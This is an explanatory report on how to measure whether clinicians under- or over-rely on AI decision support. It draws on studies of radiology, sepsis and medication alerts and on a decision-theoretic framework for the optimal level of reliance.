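# Do Clinicians Underuse AI Decision Support? Benchmarks of Optimal Reliance and Their Limits

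## What does it mean to underuse AI advice in medicine?

AI decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, alert or recommendation about a patient and leaves the final decision to the clinician. Hospitals use it to look for cancer on mammograms, warn of sepsis and check prescriptions, and some clinics now have a large language model comment on the whole consultation. Clinicians often reject the software's recommendations. If the software is accurate, patients may be worse off as a result, and researchers call this underuse or under-reliance. But every such system is sometimes wrong, and clinicians can observe and ask about things that are not in the software's data, so a good clinician will reject some of the advice. Any finding of underuse therefore depends on how much of the advice a well-informed decision-maker would have rejected.

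### Forms of decision support

An interruptive alert is a pop-up window that opens over the patient's record and requires a response before the clinician can continue. Pop-ups are the most common form of alert in practice, according to the review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested one in the neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When a patient checked in, a statistical model used diagnoses, medications, earlier visits and demographic data to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the probability was 2% or more, the system randomly displayed either a pop-up or a small notice in the patient's summary panel. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 121 of 289 visits with the pop-up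 (42%) and in 12 of 307 visits with the notice (4%).

A risk score is a prediction shown in the record as a probability or a label. The Vanderbilt notice, for example, read "elevated suicide risk score". The score doesn't interrupt clinicians, who can choose whether to consult it.

An image reader marks or names what it finds in a scan, photograph or video. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomised about 106,000 women to mammography screening with AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%.

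A language model takes in the clinician's notes and returns written advice, which often has several parts, so a clinician can follow some parts and not others. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool sends the patient's history, vital signs, test results and proposed treatment to an OpenAI model, which comments on the diagnosis and the plan. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

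### Measures of accuracy

A study needs a reference standard to judge whether an AI or a clinician was right. This is the test, follow-up or expert panel that the study treats as correct. MASAI used follow-up, counting a cancer as missed if it surfaced between screening rounds. The rates Sánchez gives for the AI-supported arm translate into these rounded counts per 10,000 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
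|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for further tests | 64 | 149 | 213 |
| Not recalled | 16 | 9,771 | 9,787 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reading catches, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the reading correctly leaves alone, here 9,771 of 9,920, or 98.5%. Prevalence is the share of all those tested who have the disease, here 0.8%. (The counts describe radiologists working with the AI, not the AI by itself.)

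Arguments about override rates depend heavily on prevalence, often implicitly. Although the specificity is very high, only 64 of the 213 recalled women had cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those with the disease. If one woman in ten had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 86% of those recalled had it. A clinician may therefore dismiss most of an accurate system's flags and be right each time, if the disease is rare enough.

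The figures also depend on the reference standard. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months after their mammograms and found a sensitivity of 54.1% for Google's AI and 43.7% for the first human reader. Both are far below the Swedish figures, presumably in part because more cancers diagnosed later count as misses when the follow-up is longer.

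Calibration applies to scores rather than yes-or-no answers. A risk score is well calibrated if, among patients with a score of 3%, about three in a hundred have the event. The 561 patients in the Vanderbilt trial had an average predicted risk of about 3.4%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts within 30 days. Walsh and colleagues found none on record. Either the model overstated the risk in these clinics, or the hospital's records missed some attempts. Prevention by screening can't explain much of the gap, since clinicians given the passive notice hardly screened anyone. A badly calibrated score can still rank patients in the right order, but a clinician who takes it at face value will act on it too often or too rarely.

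### Where clinician and AI disagree

Take any single case and compare the AI's answer with the clinician's unaided judgement, meaning what the clinician would have decided without seeing the advice. Both may be right, both may be wrong, or only one of them may be right. A reader study of ear disease shows how often each of these happens. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images of the eardrum, first alone and then, three months later, with the AI's diagnosis in view. The readers had to choose between two diseases or neither. The AI was right on 95 of the images. The published totals pin down the four combinations to within five readings each, out of 1,300:

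| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right unaided | about 790 | about 45 |
| Clinician wrong unaided | about 445 | about 20 |

When the clinician and the AI give the same answer, right or wrong, following the advice and ignoring it lead to the same decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experiment on AI advice and human neglect of base rates, therefore treats reliance as impossible to infer when a person's first decision already matches the advice. The reliance level is the share of cases in which the clinician ends up with the AI's answer, out of those where that answer differs from the clinician's unaided judgement. Yi and colleagues counted 499 such disagreements, and the readers switched to the AI's answer in 395 of them, a reliance level of 79%. Including the 801 readings where the two agreed from the start would raise the figure without any additional reliance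 on the AI.

When a clinician and the AI disagree, a clinician who is wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or keep the wrong one, and a clinician who is right can keep that answer or switch to the AI's wrong one. In the ear study, the AI was right and the reader wrong about 445 times. Readers switched to the AI's answer 379 times and ended with a wrong diagnosis in the other 65 or so. In the fifty-odd disagreements where the AI was wrong, readers adopted its answer 16 times.

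Such counts should be treated with care, because a judgement made months earlier only approximates what the clinician would have decided unaided on the day. In 33 of the ear study's 1,300 readings, a specialist or trainee first gave a correct diagnosis, the AI then agreed with it, and the reader still changed it to a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation in how the same person reads the same image three months apart. The same variation must also affect the 395 apparent acceptances.

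### Non-use, rejection and following in the wrong cases

"Underuse" can mean at least three different things. The simplest is non-use, where the clinician never opens the tool. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, noted that low uptake might explain why decision support so often fails to change outcomes, but that nobody had studied uptake systematically. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 study arms in which uptake averaged 34.2%. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* reports a British trial of a tool for muscle and joint complaints, which clinicians used for only 8.6% of eligible patients.

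Not using a tool and rejecting its advice are separate decisions, as the Kenyan clinics show. In its first version, AI Consult ran only when the clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians pressed it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, with the monthly share rising from 4% to 47% over eight months. They describe clinicians first deciding whether to open the tool, often based on whether the case looks familiar, and later deciding whether to follow its advice. They warned that overconfident clinicians may neglect a tool that runs only on request. The version in the later randomised trial ran automatically, so clinicians decided only whether to follow its advice. The Vanderbilt notice is harder to classify because a clinician who did not screen may have weighed the prediction and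 declined, or may never have looked at the notice.

Clinicians reject good advice when they see a correct recommendation and decide against it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can turn into cancer, went against correct AI guidance in 15.95% of decisions.

A clinician can also follow the AI about as often as they should and still do badly, by following it in the wrong cases. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates this problem. Participants received AI advice in four formats, from a bare overall recommendation to one with a breakdown by type of data and an explanation. They responded appropriately, by following right advice or overriding wrong advice, 61.8% of the time with the barest format and 66.9% with the richest. The share rose because participants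 followed the advice more often, which increases appropriate responses when most of the advice is right, and not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

The rest of this report is about whether clinicians who are shown AI advice reject too much of it, and whether they follow it in the right cases. It leaves out tools that clinicians never open, because those raise separate questions of workflow, training and screen design.

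### Why an override rate needs a benchmark

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that the clinician does not follow. On its own, it is almost no guide to the quality of the decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with a small calculation. Suppose that an AI is right in 60 of 90 cases with two possible diagnoses, and that a clinician follows it in 60 and overrides it in 30. If the 30 overrides fall exactly on the AI's 30 errors, the clinician gets all 90 cases right. If they all fall on cases where the AI was right, the clinician gets only 30 right, even though the override rate is still one third.

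One natural fix is to check each override against the reference standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives an example of under-reliance in which a doctor rejects an accurate diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues did a similar check on 1,000 of AI Consult's most serious alerts. An expert panel rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their decision unjustified in 71.6%. In at least 484 of these 716 unjustified decisions, clinicians had followed the advice fully or partly, so counting only outright refusals would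 have missed most of the decisions the panel faulted.

Checking case by case still judges with hindsight, though. Suppose a clinician knows that when they disagree with a certain AI, the AI is right 40% of the time and the clinician 60%, but can't tell which cases are which. The best policy is to override the AI every time. The clinician will then reject correct advice in 40% of the disagreements, but none of those rejections is a mistake given what anyone could know at the bedside. If the percentages were reversed, the best policy would be to follow the AI every time and accept wrong advice in 40% of the disagreements. A count of rejected good advice therefore proves underuse only when compared with the reliance level of a decision-maker who uses all the available information correctly to get the best expected result. Underuse is reliance below that benchmark, and overuse is reliance above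 it.

A crude benchmark for the ear study is to accept the AI's answer every time, which would have given the readers 95% accuracy. The AI was right in roughly nine of ten disagreements, and because the readers saw no confidence scores, they could judge when to doubt it only from their own impression of the image. The professors reached 89.7%, senior residents 93.8% and junior residents 86.6%. The professors overrode the AI most, in 34% of disagreements, and were right in 11 of those 26 cases. That does look like underuse, but less than the gap to 95% suggests. Of the professors' 31 final errors, 15 came after they rejected the AI's answer, 2 after they accepted it, and 14 in cases where they had agreed with the AI from the start. The benchmark may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two otologists agreed, and it is uncertain throughout the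 field whether agreement between experts amounts to the truth.

Overuse should be measured by the same standard as underuse, because most ways of reducing underuse lead clinicians to follow more advice overall, bad as well as good. Overuse is not rare. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with the results of Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, where 223 dermatologists tested on skin images relied little on the AI and heavily on themselves. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*,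 reviewed 45 studies and found that incorrect advice made clinicians perform worse in nine of the ten that tested for it. In three studies, explanations of the AI's output led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often. Such explanations would have looked harmless or even successful in a trial that reported only how many good recommendations clinicians accepted.

Jackson and colleagues therefore ask researchers to measure the accuracy of the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together. These measurements show whether the pair is more accurate than either alone, but not how often the clinician should have deferred to the AI. That depends on how much their errors overlap and on whether any information available at the time distinguishes the cases in which the AI is wrong.

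## How often do clinicians override AI advice, and what does the rate count?

Published override rates for decision support run from about 3% to 96%. Some of that range reflects real differences in behavior, since clinicians respond differently to software that reads lung scans than to a pop-up about drug doses. Much of it arises because researchers divide the number of rejected recommendations by different totals.

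### One log, several override rates

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies radiologists at a large American health system as its hospitals adopted an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients but fewer than 10% of treated ones. When doctors suspect a clot, they order a CT scan with contrast dye, and a radiologist searches hundreds of cross-sectional images for dark gaps in the bright vessels. The AI analyzes the same scan. If it detects an embolism, the radiologist sees an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious image; otherwise, the radiologist sees a grey indicator.

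The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, but those totals reach back to 2012, and the hospitals only switched on the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Both an AI answer and a radiologist's diagnosis exist for 53,880 scans. The published percentages translate into these counts, to within a few scans:

| | AI: embolism | AI: no embolism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: embolism | 4,806 | 846 | 5,652 |
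| Radiologist: no embolism | 938 | 47,290 | 48,228 |
| Total | 5,744 | 48,136 | 53,880 |

The radiologist's diagnosis differed from the AI's answer on 1,784 scans, an override rate of 3.3% across all AI results. Radiologists overrode 938 of 5,744 positive flags (16.3%) and 1.8% of negative results. Someone could therefore use the same data to argue that radiologists trust the AI or that they don't, depending on whether the rate counts all results or only positive flags.

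The rate that matters most for underuse counts only the scans where the radiologist would have disagreed with the AI when working alone. It can't be calculated from the log, because nobody recorded what the radiologist thought before the AI's answer appeared. The 1,784 final disagreements in the log are consistent with different values of this rate. Suppose they all come from such scans. If there were 2,000 of these scans, radiologists overrode the AI in 89% of the cases where it could have changed their minds, a reliance level of 11%. If there were 4,000, the override rate was 45% and the reliance level 55%.

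The override rate also depends on whether researchers average over radiologists or over scans. The paper's headline figures, 84% agreement with positive results and 97% with negative ones, are averages in which each radiologist counts equally, whatever their workload. Averaged over scans, the override rate for negative results falls from 2.8% to 1.8%. Part of the difference comes from the 44 least busy radiologists, who overrode 5.3% of negative results on average but read only 300 scans between them.

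Radiologists rejected nearly as many of the AI's negative results (846) as positive ones (938). Their acceptance rates differ (97% for negatives and 84% for positives) mainly because the AI returned about eight times as many negatives. Two equally skilled radiologists who read the same scans independently would show a similar gap, because most of these patients have no clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude from the gap that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones, but the gap could arise even if they didn't.

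### Five years of overriding the embolism AI

Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They rejected 2–3% of its negative results throughout.

Radiologists may have learned from flagged patients' outcomes that the AI is usually right, and so stopped rejecting good flags. The fall could also reflect automation bias, the tendency to check less and defer more as a system becomes familiar, in which case they would have started accepting bad flags too. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention the possibility that hospitals' concern about missed clots and lawsuits pushes radiologists towards agreement. Each of these would produce the same fall, so we can't tell them apart without knowing how many of the flags rejected in the first year were real clots.

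The share of scans diagnosed with embolism offers an indirect check. If the AI flagged about 11% of scans every year, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% should have raised that share by about two percentage points. The monthly share shows no discernible change, but it varies between 7% and 14%, which could hide a rise of that size. Alternatively, the flags or the hospitals using the AI may have changed. Five of the eight sites adopted it about a year or more after the first three, and the vendor improved the interface over the study period. Some of the fall in rejections may therefore not be due to learning or deference.

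Rejection rates varied widely among radiologists. In the first year, those at the 95th percentile rejected about 65% of positive flags. Their rate fell to 30% by year two and rose to about 50% by year five, while the median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% to rejecting none. Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of positive flags and male radiologists 18.0%, and years of experience made no clear difference. Some of this variation must be noise, because the AI flags only about one scan in nine. A radiologist who reads 20 scans sees about two flags and can reject only none, half or all of them.

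Similar override rates can also come from different behaviour. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags, while those who inspected 8% and those who inspected 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the group inspecting 8% bypassed the AI and the group inspecting 45% scrutinised it, which is a reasonable guess about motives.

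Repeat scans offer some evidence about who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot but the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans, both found one in 15%, and they disagreed in the same way again in 31%. When the AI had flagged a clot but the radiologist had rejected it, both found no clot in 65% of the repeat scans and both found one in 31%.

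These percentages are consistent with groups of only 48 and 26 patients. A repeat scan that shows no clot doesn't prove the first diagnosis wrong, because a treated clot can dissolve within weeks. When the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. Doctors also chose which patients to rescan, so the repeat scans are a poor sample of all disagreements (selective verification).

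The paper describes patient mortality as roughly unchanged after the rollout, but its outcomes table shows deaths within 30 days of the scan rising from 4.34% to 5.13% of patients. The standard error on the difference is 0.15 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. By one year the difference had shrunk to 0.14 points, well within chance. The emergency department's share of scans also rose from 56% to 75%, and the later patients may have been sicker, so the early rise in deaths isn't good evidence against the AI. These data don't yet show whether patients gained or lost when radiologists began to override less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout to estimate the AI's causal effect.

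### Medication alerts

Most research on overrides concerns older software that checks prescriptions against written rules. A rule might trigger an alert when two drugs interact, or when a dose looks too high for the patient's kidneys. Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2% (*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2020). Physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2023). Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched people prescribe on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, 2018).

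Rates like these are much higher than the embolism study's 3.3%, but they have a different denominator. They count only alerts that appeared, and leave out every prescription that the software checked and let through. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, report that 374,133 medication orders set off 39,286 alerts in an emergency department in Seoul. If the orders that raised no alert were counted as advice, as negative results are in the embolism study, an override rate of 90% in that department would become about 9%.

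Several teams reviewed patients' charts to find out whether high override rates meant bad decisions. Pharmacists, physicians and sometimes nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published research, and revised them until they agreed. They used these criteria to judge whether each override in a sample was appropriate. Nanji and colleagues carried out two such reviews, and Poly and colleagues tabulate the results. In the outpatient review, covering 2009 to 2011, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones. In their judgment, prescribers therefore wrongly overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts, although the override rates were almost identical.

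Allergy overrides are often easy to defend, because the patient may have taken the drug before without a reaction or the allergy on record may be wrong. From reviews that sorted overrides this way, hospitals could learn which alerts to fix or switch off and which ones prescribers were dismissing at some risk. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides, which suggests that the verdicts reflect real differences in risk to patients.

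Whether an override is judged appropriate still depends heavily on the criteria. Slight, Seger and colleagues, including Nanji, examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, also from 2009 to 2011, in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013). They judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues' table gives a figure of 12% for drug-interaction overrides in Nanji's outpatient review. Prescribers overrode about 60% of these alerts in both studies, so the override rates did not reflect the difference in appropriateness.

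Sampling may explain part of it. Slight and colleagues took their 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so their 68% also can't be generalized to all prescribers. The criteria probably explain more. The team classed certain dangerous drug combinations as inappropriate in advance, whatever the patient's circumstances, and another panel could draw up a longer or shorter list. Agreement between reviewers was high across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This suggests that reviewers applied their criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that the criteria were right.

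Reviewers could also miss a good reason for an override if no one had written it in the chart. Most reviews examined only overrides, so they left out bad alerts that prescribers followed.

Park and colleagues did examine both kinds of response. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts in the Seoul emergency department, judging whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor had responded well. Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts. The reviewers considered 7.3% of the alerts and 92.4% of the responses appropriate. On these figures, the doctors were right to override nearly all the alerts. The sample favours that result, since the researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers also agreed with each other much less than those in the earlier studies, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses.

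*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an earlier study of the same hospital, found that overrides increased over 18 months, and increased most among doctors who received more alerts. The trend with the embolism AI was the opposite. Radiologists confirmed most of that AI's positive flags, whereas few of the medication alerts that Park's team reviewed were useful. Both trends are consistent with clinicians learning how useful a system's warnings are. Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts because there are so many, would also explain the Korean increase.

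### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

The override rate for AI alerts depends partly on whether it includes alerts that nobody evaluated. Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to detect sepsis early, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. In a *Nature Medicine* study of its adoption, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the ones they evaluated, or about 34% of all alerts. The override rate is therefore 62% of evaluated alerts, or 66% of all alerts if those nobody evaluated count as overrides.

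By contrast, staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. This figure is more comparable to the 89% for TREWS than to the 38%, because acknowledging an alert means responding to it, while confirming one means agreeing with it. Low attention may still be a sensible response to a poor tool. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, cites an independent validation in which the Epic model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts concerned patients who had sepsis. A clinician who judged every one of those alerts correctly would have rejected 88% of them.

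The same review reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed, and cites this as evidence that such alerts can improve outcomes. This evidence is weaker than it appears because clinicians choose which alerts to act on, and the patients they respond to quickly may differ from the rest in ways that also affect survival.

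Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing patients with and without the alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. That difference measures the alert's effect without needing an override rate. Such evidence is scarce, and only three of the 11 studies in that review assessed clinical outcomes as well as diagnostic accuracy. For early warning systems more broadly, *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* found a faster staff reaction in only 7 of 70 reported outcomes.

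Recent deployments give further reasons to interpret the override rate carefully. If each display counts as a recommendation to screen, clinicians in the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial overrode 58% of the pop-ups and 96% of the passive notices, although the same model produced both. When a language model gives written advice, as in the Kenyan clinics, the rate also depends on how one counts advice that clinicians follow in part.

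### What the logs miss

A log records what the software displayed and what the clinician did next, but not whether the clinician read the advice. Radiologists in the embolism study moved the cursor over about 24% of positive alerts, on average, before signing their reports. They may well have noticed some of the others, since the orange alert is visible without doing so. As with the Vanderbilt notice, the data can't show whether a radiologist considered and rejected an alert or never saw it.

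Agreement is just as ambiguous, because the clinician may have reached the same answer alone. For the typical radiologist in the embolism study, 99.7% of cases were already open when the AI's alert arrived, and many radiologists began dictating as soon as they opened a scan. Radiologists diagnosed embolism in 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% after it. The AI may have changed which patients received the diagnosis while barely changing the total, or it may have changed very little. Either case could produce a reported agreement rate of 84% or 97%.

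With sepsis, the AI and the clinician can agree because the clinician has already suspected or treated the condition. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in 63% when the analysis used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% before they ordered a blood culture. Part of its apparent success came from picking up signs that clinicians were already worried. In a small trial of ways to deliver sepsis alerts, *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, clinicians acknowledged all 48 alerts, but only 56–60% of the acknowledgements came before the recommended treatment was complete.

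Clinicians who dismiss an alert don't necessarily disagree with it. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said that they dismissed Epic's alert when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis, or when they weren't part of the team in charge. Others dismiss an alert and later follow its advice. In the Harvard practices, prescribers could override a drug-interaction alert by promising to monitor the patient or adjust the dose. For overrides they had judged appropriate, Slight and colleagues checked the charts to see whether prescribers had kept these promises. Prescribers had monitored the patient in 43 of 121 cases and had adjusted the dose, or monitored with a view to adjusting it, in 21 of 35. A log would count all 156 cases as overrides, although prescribers at least partly followed the alert's advice in 64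 of them and didn't do what they had promised in the other 92.

Logs can also record an alert as accepted when the doctor in effect overrode it. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 alerts, of which 200 were logged as overridden and 182 as accepted. The charts showed that many doctors had cancelled a prescription when the alert appeared, then ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. Counting these reorders as overrides raised the total to 355 and the override rate in the sample from 52% to 93%.

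Some of these errors raise the rate and others lower it, so no standard correction will fix it. A hospital could recover the missing denominator by asking clinicians for a provisional decision before they see the AI's answer, much as the ear study did. This takes time and may change how they think about the case. The hospital could instead withhold the AI's answer for a random sample of patients and compare decisions made with and without it. That would show how much the advice changes decisions on average, but not in which cases a clinician changed their mind.

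## How is the best level of reliance calculated?

A hospital that recorded its clinicians' unaided judgements would know how often they follow the AI's advice when it differs from their own judgement, but not how often they should. The usual rule counts every rejection of right advice as under-reliance and every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. It can't show how often clinicians should follow the AI because it depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, which they don't know when they decide.

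Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that grading reliance by its outcome can mean grading identical decisions differently. Suppose two loan applicants have the same details and the AI makes the same recommendation for both, but only one later defaults. Following the AI then counts as appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead. On their definition, people rely appropriately if they accept the AI's advice when they can expect it to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

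Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a calculation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from a contradiction in the research. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But when researchers apply the usual rule to such results, they often find that most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much.

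### How the usual rule misleads

In an invented example, a clinician and an AI each decide whether 1,000 scans show a blood clot. They disagree on 200 scans, and since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. In 50 of these disagreements, the scan is blurred because the patient moved. The clinician can see the blur, and the AI does badly on blurred scans.

| | Scans | AI right | Clinician right unaided |
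|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Disagreements, clear scan | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Disagreements, blurred scan | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 890 | 830 |

Clinician A overrides the AI in 100 of the 200 disagreements, 40 of them on blurred scans and 60 on clear ones. Because A can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong within each group, A can expect to be right on 34 of the 50 blurred scans and 84 of the 150 clear ones. Adding the 760 correct agreements gives an expected total of 878 correct answers.

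A would have done better by never overriding the AI, which would have given 890 correct answers. Yet by the usual rule, A trusts the AI too much, because A ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 66 of the 110 scans the AI got wrong (60%) and rejected its right answer on only 56 of the other 890 (6%). The rule misleads partly because in 40 of the 66 "over-reliance" errors, A and the AI made the same mistake independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls this way of counting the traditional view, and 10 of the 22 studies it reviews use it.

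### From reliance level to reliance loss

Guo and colleagues compare A with an imaginary rational decision-maker. She sees the case, the clinician's unaided answer and the AI's answer, and she knows how often each has been right in similar cases. She picks whichever answer has the higher expected score. Here the score is the number of correct answers, but it could weight some errors more than others, which would change the best choice.

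A accepted the AI's answer in 100 of the 200 disagreements, a reliance level (γ) of 50%.

The baseline, R₀, is the better of the two scores that the clinician and the AI would get alone:

R₀ = max(clinician alone, AI alone) = max(830, 890) = 890

To reach this score, the decision-maker needs to know the two track records but nothing about the individual case. In the ear study, this baseline is 95%, the score readers would have achieved by always accepting the AI's answer.

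The benchmark, R, is her score when she also uses what she can see in each case. She accepts the AI's answer on the 150 clear scans and overrides it on the 50 blurred ones:

R = 760 + 120 + 40 = 920

Her reliance level is 75%, so the optimal reliance level is 75% and the optimal override rate is 25%. The benchmark can't fall below the baseline, because she could always ignore the details of the case. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that information never has negative value when it is used optimally. People may still do worse with it if they give it too much or too little weight.

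The value of combining the two, Δ, is the difference between benchmark and baseline:

Δ = R − R₀ = 920 − 890 = 30

A scored 42 below the benchmark. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate one more score, Rₘ(γ), the best that anyone could get at A's reliance level. They rank the disagreements by how much likelier the AI is to be right than the clinician, and accept its answers from the top of the list until they have accepted as many as A did. At 50%, that means accepting the AI's answer on 100 clear scans and overriding it on the other 50 clear scans and all 50 blurred ones, which gives 760 + 80 + 10 + 40 = 890. With B for the clinician's actual score, the two losses are:

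Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ = (920 − 890) / 30 = 1.0

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ = (890 − 878) / 30 = 0.4

A lost 30 cases by overriding the AI too often and another 12 by overriding it on the wrong scans. When the losses are expressed as proportions instead of cases, a total above 1 means the clinician did worse than the baseline, as A did.

Clinician B also overrides the AI in exactly 25% of disagreements, but at random. B can expect 875 correct answers, three fewer than A.

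| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Rational decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate in disagreements | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Reliance level | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Correct answers | 878 | 875 | 920 |
| Best possible at that reliance level | 890 | 920 | 920 |
| Reliance loss, in cases | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss, in cases | 12 | 45 | 0 |

A hospital that audited only the override rate would send clinician A for retraining and present clinician B as an example to others. Matching the optimal rate is therefore no evidence that a clinician uses the AI well.

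The losses are measured in correct answers rather than in distance from the optimal reliance rate because that distance can be harmless. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case in which neither the human nor the AI has any information about the correct answer. Any reliance level between 0% and 100% then gives the same poor result, so someone 40 points away from the optimum would do no worse.

The reliance loss doesn't show whether a clinician underuses or overuses the AI. A clinician who never overrode the AI would also have a reliance loss of 30 cases, so one has to compare the reliance levels to tell which problem it is.

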